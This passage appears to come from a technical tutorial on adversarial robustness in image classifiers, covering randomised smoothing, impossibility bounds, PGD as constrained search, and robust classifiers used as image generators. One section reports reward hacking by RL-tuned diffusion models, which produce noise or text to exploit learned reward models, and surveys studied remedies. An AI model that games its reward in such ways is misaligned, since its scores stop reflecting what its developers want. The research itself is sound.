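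Within a single method, clean accuracy usually falls as robust accuracy rises. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found this in two sizes of network trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight on robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports a modest loss of clean accuracy from its l-infinity defence, and describes this as a common trade-off.

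Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that no training method can avoid it, because the features that make a classifier accurate may differ from those that make it robust. A simplified example for an l2 ball of radius 0.5 has two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two features:

- Feature A is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 95% of images.
- Feature B is 0.1 or −0.1, and its sign always matches the label.

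A classifier that relies on B is right on every clean image, but an attacker can reverse B by moving it 0.2, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that relies on A has a clean accuracy of 95%, and its robust accuracy is also 95% because the attacker can't move A past zero. To score above 95% on clean images, a classifier must follow B in some of the cases where the two features disagree. The attacker can turn ordinary images of the other class into those cases, and robust accuracy falls to 47.5% or less.

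The example works because images with different labels can be only 0.2 apart, so their balls overlap. If images with different labels were always more than 2ε apart, their balls would not overlap, and a classifier could be perfect on both measures by giving every point in each ball the label of its centre. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the images in several standard collections are this well separated at the usual l-infinity radii. For those images, the trade-off must come from how networks learn or from how much data they have, though even if a perfect classifier exists, it could be very hard to find.

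Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how robustness is defined. The usual objective requires the same prediction throughout the ball, even where the image has become more ambiguous and a good classifier should be less certain. They proposed training the model to match the true label probabilities as the image changes.

A fixed radius may also contribute to this drawback. Ding and colleagues showed that when the training radius is smaller than an image's margin (its distance to the nearest error), adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin, which forces the margin to grow. When the radius is larger than the margin, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin may not grow. Their method, which sets a separate radius for each image, matched the best fixed-radius models without radius tuning.

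Results since 2017 show that much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the wide network of 2017, which was evaluated with an easier test. The newer model is a much larger network, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It is still unknown whether any loss would remain with unlimited data.

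### What can be proved

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's answer.

One kind of certificate relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. If the margin can't change by more than K per unit of l2 distance, an image with margin m is safe up to a distance of m/K. For the original two-pixel classifier, K is 5 and m is 0.3, so m/K gives the exact distance, 0.06. For a deep network, the best available value of K may be far too large. Developers can force K to be small during training, but Ding and colleagues remark that limiting K across the whole network often harms accuracy.

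Randomised smoothing avoids having to analyse the network at all. It starts from any base classifier f and defines a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common label, A, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up, B. The smoothed classifier returns A for every perturbation with an l2 length below

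R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The derivation asks how much damage a perturbation δ could do if f were the worst base classifier consistent with these probabilities. Adding δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. For any noisy image, the ratio of its probability densities before and after the move depends only on its position along the direction of δ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the region that starts with probability pA and loses the most is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Measured from x along δ, that boundary is at σΦ⁻¹(pA). After the move, the region's probability is

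Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A remains the most likely class as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since Φ is increasing, we can compare its arguments, and solving the inequality for ‖δ‖₂ gives ‖δ‖₂ < R.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At a distance of 0.5, the probability of A is at least 61% and the probability of B is at most 39%.

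Gaussian noise suits l2 distance because it is the same in every direction, so only the length of δ matters. But the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of 27.7, 43 times the certified radius in this example. The base classifier has to recognise objects despite this noise. Raising σ extends the radius for given pA and pB but also makes the images harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls.

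Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. If f returns A for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99993. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Certifying a larger radius at the same σ and confidence would require more samples. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f itself.

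Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019 and showed that no larger radius holds for every base classifier with the same pA and pB. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 43% at a radius of 0.5. The 20 l2 models in Bunzel's survey average 76% accuracy at that radius under AutoAttack, but their robustness isn't proven. Part of the gap may come from robust images that smoothing can't certify.

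On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. But on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 is an RMS distance of only a third of a grey level, and a sixth of the radius of 3 that researchers usually use for attacks on such images.

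### A limit that applies to every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a result in the other direction. They consider all possible n by n pixel images with h colour channels and b bits per value, scaled from 0 to 1. A class is the set of all images to which a classifier gives the same label. They call a class "interesting" if it is not empty and contains at most half of all possible images. A class is r-robust at a given radius if at least a fraction r of its images keep their label under every perturbation within that radius.

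For l2 distance, their theorems state that for any classifier and any c > 0:

- No interesting class is 2e^(−2c²)-robust at a radius of √(2 + c·n·√h).
- No interesting class is 2e^(−c²/2)-robust at a radius of c + 2n√h/2ᵇ.

The proofs use a property of high-dimensional spaces that also explains why nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. If a set fills at most half of the space, most of its points are near its edge, so a short move can take most of them outside the set.

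The second bound is the stricter one for CIFAR-10 images, which have n = 32, h = 3 and b = 8, making the term 2n√h/2ᵇ equal to 0.43. At a radius of 2.1, fewer than half of the images in any interesting class can be robust, and at 3.7, fewer than 1%. Below about 1.6, the formula gives a fraction above one and rules out nothing. The standard radius of 0.5 is well below that, so the theorem sets no limit on the scores in Bunzel's survey.

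For ImageNet-sized images with 8 bits per value, the bound is uninformative below a radius of 4.2, which is again above the usual radius of 3. But with 16 bits per value, it implies that fewer than 2.4% of the images in any interesting class are robust at a radius of 3. Finer gradations shrink the second term, and the bound then hardly depends on image size.

Even at larger radii, the theorem describes all possible arrays of pixel values, weighted equally, rather than photographs in particular. Nearly all of these arrays look like coloured static, so a classifier could be robust on every photograph that anyone will ever take and still satisfy the theorem by being fragile on the static.

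Dai and Gifford's example of a fairly robust classifier illustrates the difference. It averages all the values in an image and returns one label if the average is below one half and the other label otherwise. They use it to prove that their bounds grow with n about as slowly as possible. In a random CIFAR-sized image, the average is so close to one half that an l2 perturbation of about 0.2 typically changes the label. In a photograph with an average brightness of 0.4, the average has to rise by 0.1, which takes an l2 distance of at least 5.5. The classifier is therefore fragile on typical static and robust on many photographs, though it is useless for recognising objects.

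The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone who labels images on a screen and leaves static unlabelled, while a computer repeats the earlier answer for any image that reappears. If at least half of all possible images get no label, the labelled ones form an interesting class, and small perturbations can turn most of them into images that the person would not label. People are also sensitive to small changes when distance is measured by the number of changed pixels. A few thin strokes add a recognisable parachute to a photograph, or even to static, while altering only a small share of the pixels. Dai and Gifford conclude that because people are not robust to every small change, a vision system meant to agree with people should not be either.

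## What remains of the framework without the classifier?

When PGD attacks a classifier, the label affects only the loss. Each step follows a gradient, and the projection keeps the perturbation within a fixed radius. Neither operation depends on which function is being differentiated, so we can replace the loss with almost any other objective and run the same search.

### The general form

Setting up such a search means choosing a reference point z₀, a space to move in (pixels, activations or weights, for instance), a distance d, a radius ε and an objective J. The problem is then

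max over z of J(z), subject to d(z, z₀) ≤ ε

In an l2 attack on a classifier, z₀ is the original image, d is the l2 distance between pixel values, and J is the cross-entropy loss for the true label.

How much J can change within a given radius depends on what J measures. Suppose J is instead the average of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its gradient has 3,072 equal entries of 1/3,072, so its length is 1/√3,072 = 0.018. Within a radius of 0.5, the average can rise by at most 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels, and the best perturbation brightens every value equally. Perturbations within the same radius can make an undefended network misclassify most images, because the network's scores are far more sensitive to changes in the image than the average brightness is.

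PGD also needs J to have a useful gradient. The size of an image's JPEG file doesn't have one, because JPEG compression involves rounding. A search based on file size therefore needs the same workarounds as an attack on a defence that rounds its inputs.

### Searching, training and testing

The l2 ball can be a search region. For example, an editor might start with a photograph of a dog and change it to raise a robust model's score for "cat", while the radius limits how far the picture can change.

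A developer can also train a model against all the perturbations in the ball, even if the model isn't a classifier. For a network that removes blur, PGD searches at each update for the change to the blurred input that most damages the restored picture, and the developer trains the network to restore the original picture despite that change. The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues combines both uses by nesting the search inside the training.

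Testing for closeness needs no objective, gradient or PGD, because the output already exists. Suppose a generated image of 3,072 values has an RMS distance of 0.02 from a training image. The l2 distance is 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.1, so the image passes a test with a radius of 2. The answer is exact, but l2 distance is an imperfect measure of similarity, so a copy shifted sideways by one pixel could fail.

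The table applies the general form to the main uses.

| Task | Use of the ball | What changes | Distance measured from | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a classifier | Search | Input pixels | The original image | Raise the classification loss |
| Adversarial training | Training | Input pixels, then the model's weights | Each training image | Raise the loss over pixels, lower it over weights |
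| Editing an image | Search | Pixels | The starting image | Raise the score of a chosen class |
| Testing human vision | Search | Pixels | The original photograph | Change a model's response, then show people the result |
| Attacking a model that outputs images or sound | Search | The input | The original input | Damage or redirect the output |
| Perturbing the inside of a network | Search or training | Activations or weights | Their original values | Change the loss or the output |
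| Detecting copies | Test | Nothing | A reference image | None |

### A fixed limit or a penalty

Instead of setting a limit, we can subtract a penalty that grows with distance and maximise

J(δ) − λ‖δ‖²

where λ is the price of moving away from the reference point. If J is linear with gradient g, the best perturbation is g/(2λ), which has length ‖g‖/(2λ). To get the same answer from a ball, we set ε to that length. With ‖g‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the matching λ is 25.

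For a curved objective, consider the best point on the edge of the ball. The gradient there must point straight outwards, along δ, because otherwise the search could still gain by sliding along the edge. The penalised objective is level where the gradient equals 2λδ. Both conditions hold at the same point if

λ = ‖∇J‖ / (2ε)

with the gradient taken at the solution. If the best point lies inside the ball, the limit has no effect and λ is zero.

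This formula is hard to use in advance because we don't know the gradient at the solution until we have found it. The right λ also depends on the scale of the objective. Multiplying J by 10 leaves the best point in the ball unchanged, but λ has to rise from 25 to 250 to give that same point.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that in convex problems a penalty with the right coefficient reproduces the constrained solution, provided that coefficient exists. A maximisation problem is convex in this sense only if its objective never curves upwards. Without convexity, there may be no such coefficient. Their counterexample uses sines and cosines, but an l2 penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose a single pixel can rise by δ, between 0 and 1, and the objective is J = δ³. Maximising J within a radius of 0.5 gives δ = 0.5. Maximising δ³ − λδ² instead, where λ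 is the penalty coefficient, gives δ = 1 when λ is below 1, δ = 0 when λ is above 1, and a tie between the two when λ equals 1, so no value of λ gives 0.5.

Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can require repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case where it took seven complete training runs to find an acceptable penalty coefficient for a network that needed at least half its weights set to zero. In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, although a finer sweep might have. A method that adjusted the coefficient during training succeeded with 15 of 20 step sizes.

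They recommend penalties for preferences without a clear threshold, and projection for firm requirements when projecting takes little computation. Projection onto an l2 ball takes one rescaling, so a fixed radius is usually the easier choice, and it can be interpreted directly in grey levels. Projection onto a perceptual ball has no such shortcut, which is why the stronger perceptual attack described earlier uses a penalty.

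### Why closeness helps when the objective is wrong

People often optimise a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a network's prediction of how much viewers will like an image. Here is a small example of what can go wrong. Let the true value of a change δ be

u·δ − ½‖δ‖²

and let the proxy, the quantity we can measure, be

(u + e)·δ

The unit vector u is the direction of real improvement. The error e has length 2 and is perpendicular to u. The proxy also leaves out the penalty for large changes, ½‖δ‖².

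The vector u + e has length √5, so the best perturbation for the proxy is ε(u + e)/√5. Only the part along u improves anything, and that part has length ε/√5 = 0.447ε. The true gain is therefore

0.447ε − ½ε²

| Radius | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.447 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.894 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4.47 | −1.11 |

The true gain peaks at a radius of 0.447 and turns negative beyond 0.894, while the proxy keeps rising. Someone who saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop. A penalty with λ = 2.5 reaches the same peak, but one with λ below 1.25 makes the result worse than the starting point.

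A limit on distance works here because it bounds the proxy's error. In a small ball, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the proxy overstates the true value by at most 2ε + ½ε². But the limit doesn't correct the proxy's direction. Moving along u would give a true gain of 0.5, five times the most that following the proxy can achieve. If e were −2u, the proxy would point directly away from improvement, and every radius above zero would do harm. Staying close always limits the loss, but it produces a gain only if the proxy points at least partly the right way near the reference point.

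### How image generators exploit their rewards

Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that fits a written prompt. Developers often train them further with reinforcement learning, which scores the generated images and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. The score, or reward, often comes from another neural network, so the generator can end up exploiting that network's errors, as PGD does with a classifier. People call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

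*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports two clear cases of over-optimising a reward. A generator rewarded for large JPEG files eventually produced fine-grained noise with no recognisable content. In the other case, the reward measured how well a vision-language model's description of each image matched the prompt. When asked for a given number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many, and one picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

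Black and colleagues knew of no general remedy and chose by hand the last saved version of each model before its images deteriorated. This indirectly limits the distance from the original weights, since a generator has usually moved less after fewer updates.

Later work explains the failure much as the proxy example does. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models learn to judge ordinary images, so their scores become unreliable when optimisation produces other kinds of images. *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that the resulting images "resemble adversarial attacks on the reward models".

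### Restraining the generator

The most direct remedy keeps the weights close to their original values. Luo and colleagues trained a generator on rewards alone, without any images, and penalized the squared l2 distance between its weights and the pretrained ones. Without the penalty, the generator easily collapsed into producing bad images, even when they combined several rewards. FID measures how far the feature statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. With the penalty, their four-step generator had an FID of 33.8, compared with 29.1 for the original 25-step model and 52.0 and 55.5 for two earlier reward-trained generators. The three reward-trained systems differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

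Another approach leaves the weights alone and optimises the starting noise for each image. The space in which this optimisation is restrained matters, because Zhai and colleagues prove that nearby noise vectors can lead to different distributions of images. An earlier method that restrained only the noise produced an attractive picture without a fly when the prompt asked for one, and almost completely black images when the reward was darkness.

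Zhai and colleagues instead penalise the difference between the distributions of images produced from the new noise and from the original noise, using an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Their images were closer than the earlier method's to a set of 900 images from the unmodified generator, scoring 0.063 against 0.281 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. People preferred their images in 80% of comparisons on an older generator, but in only 56% on a newer one. Their average rewards were lower than the earlier method's, as one would expect if the earlier method gained part of its reward by exploiting the scorer.

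Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, do constrain the noise, but much more strictly. They convert the noise vector to frequencies and divide the coefficients into blocks of 16. In each block, the l1 and l2 norms must equal the values expected of random Gaussian noise. This stops the optimiser from concentrating a pattern in a few frequencies. The exact projection onto the set of vectors that meet this condition takes 0.04% of the running time, and in the experiments they apply it to both the noise and the gradient at every step.

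After 200 steps, the predicted aesthetic score had risen from 6.0 to 8.9, compared with 7.1 for the best penalty method. PickScore, a reward Hwang and Sung weren't optimising, stayed at 0.220. This is encouraging, but PickScore is also a learned predictor of human preferences and could share some of the aesthetic model's mistakes. The result is consistent with the proof by Zhai and colleagues, which concerns distance from one noise vector. The set that Hwang and Sung use contains noise vectors very far from the starting one, as long as they have the right statistics.

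Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, found a more specific symptom. Their generators turn noise into an image by following a velocity, a vector that gives the direction and speed of change at each step. Reinforcement learning made these vectors 5% to 15% longer. If every velocity grew by 10%, the mean squared size of the generated result, before its conversion to pixels, would rise by about 20%. The images had exaggerated contrast and over-sharpened edges. Shortening the velocities after training didn't fix this, so they added a penalty during training:

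λ · max(0, (‖v‖² − ‖v_ref‖²) / ‖v_ref‖²)

Here v is the current velocity and v_ref is the original model's velocity at the same point. There is no penalty inside a ball of radius ‖v_ref‖ centred on zero, so v can change direction freely if its length doesn't exceed ‖v_ref‖. The usual KL penalty for these generators is ‖v − v_ref‖², which discourages any departure from the original velocity.

Two AI judges preferred the images made with the length penalty in all seven combinations of generator, training method and reward, and the rewards hardly changed. In one combination, Pan and colleagues also compared the penalty with stopping ordinary training early. The penalised model had a higher reward and a higher realism score than any of the three saved versions they tried, so early stopping doesn't account for the improvement there.

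Developers of recent generators use both kinds of remedy, restraining the model and repairing the reward. *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image model trained with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001) meant to reduce reward hacking and keep the images varied. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) changes the objective instead of the allowed distance, applying an "anti-reward-hack veto" before adding several rewards together.

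### Close to one image or to a distribution

Keeping an image within a ball around a reference image is different from keeping it within a distribution of plausible images. Suppose the plausible images are the points on a circle of radius 1, and the reference image is (1, 0). The point (1.1, 0) is only 0.1 from the reference but off the circle, like a photograph with an adversarial perturbation. The point (−1, 0) is 2 away but on the circle, like a good photograph of something else. An editor who wants to preserve a particular picture therefore needs the ball, while a developer who wants plausible pictures of any kind needs the distribution constraint.

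No formula describes the set of plausible images, so nobody can project onto it exactly. *Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the projection with a diffusion model's denoiser. Given a noisy input, an ideal denoiser returns the average of the clean examples that could have produced it, weighted by their probability given that input. The method takes a gradient step on the objective, moves the result part of the way towards its denoised version, and repeats both steps as the noise level falls.

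In the simplest case Zhang and colleagues analyse, the data follow a normal distribution within a flat subspace. The denoiser removes everything outside the subspace and slightly shrinks what remains. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it keeps 99% of the component inside the subspace. As the noise falls to zero, the denoiser becomes an exact projection. For bounded convex sets, they prove that the error is at most a constant times the noise level. The proofs assume a perfect denoiser and training data that represent the allowed set faithfully. The experiments cover planning and control problems, not photographs.

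Even an exact projection of this kind only makes each output plausible. A generator that returned the same good photograph for every prompt would meet this constraint, although its outputs would be nothing like the full distribution. A KL penalty discourages this because it also depends on how often each image appears, but it doesn't rule out copying. A generator that drew one of its training images at random each time would match their distribution perfectly, so detecting copies still requires measuring the distance to individual images.

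## How does a search inside an l2 ball make or edit images?

A targeted PGD search edits a photograph by raising a classifier's score for a chosen class, while the ball limits the change. If the classifier is robust, features of that class appear in the photograph, whereas an ordinary classifier usually adds only faint noise. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used robust classifiers to generate pictures, turn horses into zebras, enlarge small images and fill in missing patches. For every task they ran PGD on the input of a ResNet-50, a standard classifier design, trained against l2-bounded perturbations, without a separate generator. Their ImageNet classifier is only 45% accurate, but it produces recognisable features of many classes.

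### Why one classifier gives noise and another gives features

An ordinary classifier gives the new class almost full confidence after the search has moved the image a very short way. The loss is then close to zero, so a larger radius doesn't help. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) shows an example in which confidence jumps at once but only high-frequency noise appears. With a robust classifier, small changes hardly affect the score, so the search has to go farther, and the changes that raise the score are visible ones, such as stripes or fur.

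In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named this property "perceptually aligned gradients". They also found it in classifiers that use randomised smoothing, so it doesn't depend on training with PGD.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Santurkar and colleagues describe robust training as a prior that stops the model from relying on imperceptible features, so changing its prediction requires a visible change to the image. This explains why the changes are large, but not why they look like objects rather than meaningless patterns.

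*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Real images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel arrays. Suppose that images have two coordinates and that the second is zero in every real image. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ can work well on real images, and ordinary training doesn't remove the 10 because it never affects their scores. But the gradient of the score is (1, 10), so an attack moves almost straight off the manifold. Adversarial training penalises the large second weight, because it lets a perturbation of length ε lower the score by about 10ε. Setting that weight to zero reduces the drop to at most ε without changing any prediction on real images. The gradient is then (1, 0), which points towards other real images.

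The paper's first theorem shows that, for very small Gaussian noise, the share of the classifier's response that comes from noise off the manifold equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. Being insensitive to noise off the manifold is therefore the same property as having gradients along the manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with increasing robustness. Sensitivity off the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still more robustness, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. They also compared each classifier's gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction that makes an image more probable. The two were most similar at intermediate robustness. They did not prove that adversarial training must behave this way.

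Another explanation treats the classifier as a hidden generative model. On this view, the score for class y is the logarithm of an unnormalised joint probability of the image and the label, so raising the score moves the image towards more probable images of that class. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) interprets adversarial training as approximately fitting such a model, with the PGD examples serving as the improbable images.

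The two explanations overlap, but they differ about parts of an image unrelated to the label. A generative model must represent those parts, whereas Srinivas and colleagues expect the gradient of an ideal classifier to ignore them. In a test on MNIST digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added, the robust network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this gap was much wider than in an ordinary network. The result favours the geometric account, though only on a very simple task.

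Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that classifiers trained directly to have aligned gradients became substantially more robust.

It is less clear how robust the classifier should be. Santurkar and colleagues report almost identical results on CIFAR-10 with training radii of 0.5 and 1. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) chose a radius of only 0.05 on ImageNet because they found that strong robustness loses fine edges and detail. But their method also uses a second network that compares small patches with the original photograph, so it relies less on the classifier.

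### Four tasks and their objectives

To generate an image of class y, Santurkar and colleagues solve

minimise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

The starting image x₀ is a random seed. The search is deterministic, so all the variety comes from the seeds. The method computes the mean and covariance of each class's training images and draws seeds from the Gaussian distribution with those values. For ImageNet, it does this at a quarter of the full width and height, then enlarges the seed. The seed has roughly the right colours and layout for its class but no sharp objects.

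Image translation uses the same search, with the ball centred on a photograph. To turn horses into zebras, researchers train a robust classifier to tell the two apart, then alter a horse photograph to raise its "zebra" score. The method needs no matched pairs of pictures, but it can only change features the classifier has learned to use. A classifier trained against l-infinity perturbations seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and its translations were implausible.

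For super-resolution, the centre is the small image enlarged by copying each pixel into a block, written ↑(x_L):

minimise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − ↑(x_L)‖₂ ≤ ε

When the search was used to restore photographs shrunk eightfold, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means less squared error) was 21.53, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard smoothing method. These ratios correspond to RMS errors of about 21.4 and 22.0 grey levels. The search's results looked much sharper, but they were still about 33 in l2 distance from the original photographs. The search could move only 8 from its starting point, so a typical original was outside the ball, and the new detail is a plausible guess at what was lost.

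Inpainting fills in a missing patch, and here the main restraint is a penalty:

minimise L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the images value by value, so the penalty applies only to changes outside the patch. A ball alone couldn't do this, because it limits the total size of the change but not where in the picture the change occurs. The published settings also include a radius of 21, so the experiment combined a penalty with a ball. Some failures were believable pictures that differed from the original, and others were obviously wrong.

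The search becomes a paint tool if it maximizes a single activation near the end of the network instead of the class score. The user marks a region, and the search adds a feature such as grass or sky there, with the same kind of penalty on changes outside it.

### What the radius still does

The table lists the settings for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

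| Task | l2 radius | RMS in grey levels | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the ImageNet classifier | 3 | 2 | 7 of 0.5 |
| Super-resolution, restricted ImageNet | 8 | 5 | 40 of 1 |
| Super-resolution, CIFAR-10 to full size | 15 | 10 | 50 of 1 |
| Inpainting, restricted ImageNet | 21 | 14 | 720 of 0.1 |
| Generation, ImageNet | 40 | 26 | 60 of 1 |
| Translation, ImageNet classifier | 60 | 39 | 80 of 1 |
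| Translation, horses and zebras | 60 | 39 | 80 of 0.5 |
| Demonstration, restricted ImageNet | 300 | 197 | 500 of 1 |

Image generation uses an l2 radius of 40, about 13 times the training radius of 3. Adversarial training teaches the model to make stable predictions only within the smaller radius around each photograph, so useful gradients aren't guaranteed at the larger one. The generated images are evidence that the gradients often remain useful there.

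An l2 ball of radius 40 is large enough to allow visible changes and changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of 19. The ball still keeps the image close to the broad colours and layout of its seed, so different seeds produce different images.

A radius of 60 allows a large local change or a moderate change everywhere. If a horse fills a fifth of the picture and nothing else changes, the horse's pixel values can move by 88 grey levels (RMS), enough to add stripes. The ball is too small to reach most other photographs. Two photographs with unrelated pixel values and a standard deviation of 0.25 would be about 137 apart.

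In the horse and zebra experiments, however, the number of steps limited the search, and the ball had no effect. The search starts from the photograph and takes 80 steps of 0.5, so it can move at most 40 away and never reaches the edge of the ball at 60.

The radius of 300 comes from a demonstration in which the search turns one photograph into images of several other classes. No two images of this size can be more than √150,528 ≈ 388 apart, and for most photographs the farthest valid image is closer than that. It is 194 away from a uniformly mid-grey image and about 296 away from a photograph whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A ball of radius 300 around either one contains every possible image, so any resemblance to the original must come from the starting point and the path of the search.

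### Two scores that disagree

Santurkar and colleagues compared their pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to fool a second network, which is trained to tell the generator's pictures from real ones.

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, 259.0 compared with 233.1, where higher is better. But its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was much worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. On CIFAR-10, its Inception Score was lower than BigGAN's, at 7.5 compared with 9.22.

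The Inception Score depends on the predictions of a classifier called Inception:

exp( average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the prediction for one image and p(y) is the average prediction over all the images. When p(y) is uniform over 1,000 classes, the score is 1,000 if Inception assigns all the probability to one class for each image, and 333 if it splits the probability equally between three classes. Real ImageNet training images score 331.9.

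Adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, so a search that raises one classifier's confidence tends to raise the confidence of others. Santurkar and colleagues attribute their high score to this, since their pictures "are essentially adversarial examples". The score also doesn't measure variety within a class, so a single image per class, repeated thousands of times, could score 1,000.

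FID uses Inception's internal features. If these have means μ and covariances Σ for the generated and the real images, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Unusual textures and a lack of variety both shift these statistics, even when a classifier labels every image with confidence. GANs are also trained directly to make pictures that another network can't distinguish from real ones, so BigGAN had an advantage on this measure.

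FID relies on a non-robust network as well, and a generator can exploit it. Some generators are now trained directly on Fréchet distances, so *AdvFD* (2026) also reports the distance in the features of three networks not used in its training.

### After diffusion models

Diffusion models and their relatives have since outperformed both BigGAN and the plain robust classifier. *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (2026) reports an FID of 1.51 for one such model on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

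Robust classifiers have also become better at making images when developers train them to generate. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss to ordinary adversarial training. PGD starts from photographs outside the training classes and takes T normalised steps that raise log Σ exp f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the score for class y. The second loss trains the network to give this quantity a high value on real training images and a low value on the search results. As the network improves, the search has to produce more realistic images to reach a high value. There is no ball, so the number of steps limits how far the search moves from the starting photograph.

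| Model, ImageNet 256 × 256 | FID | Inception Score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 15.12 | 286.2 | 64.9% |
| The same, after joint training (T = 30) | 5.28 | 319.3 | 56.0% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L, after joint training | 3.29 | 310.2 | 75.8% |
| ADM-G, diffusion (2021) | 4.59 | 186.7 | |
| DiT-XL/2-G, diffusion (2023) | 2.27 | 278.2 | |

The best jointly trained classifier beats some well-known diffusion models and needs only 36 search steps, compared with their 250, but it remains well behind the newest generators. Yin and colleagues think its high Inception Score probably comes from the same optimisation of confidence as before. Another of their networks has an Inception Score of 358.0, higher than the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real images.

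The results depend heavily on the starting images. Yin and colleagues start their searches from real photographs, which already contain natural textures, whereas the 2019 searches started from Gaussian seeds. This may explain much of the difference between the FIDs of 36.0 and 15.12 for two robust ResNet-50s. For the ConvNeXt-L before joint training, Yin and colleagues' table gives an FID of 44.46 at zero steps, so searching with that network apparently did not improve the starting photographs. The network was robust in l-infinity distance, but that did not make it a useful generator.

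In theory, joint training teaches the network which images are plausible but not how common they are, because every plausible image gets the same total score. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also aims to combine accuracy, robustness and generation, by aligning the scores of clean, adversarial and generated images.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. A doctor might ask how an X-ray would need to look for the diagnosis to change. Augustin and colleagues define it with a ball:

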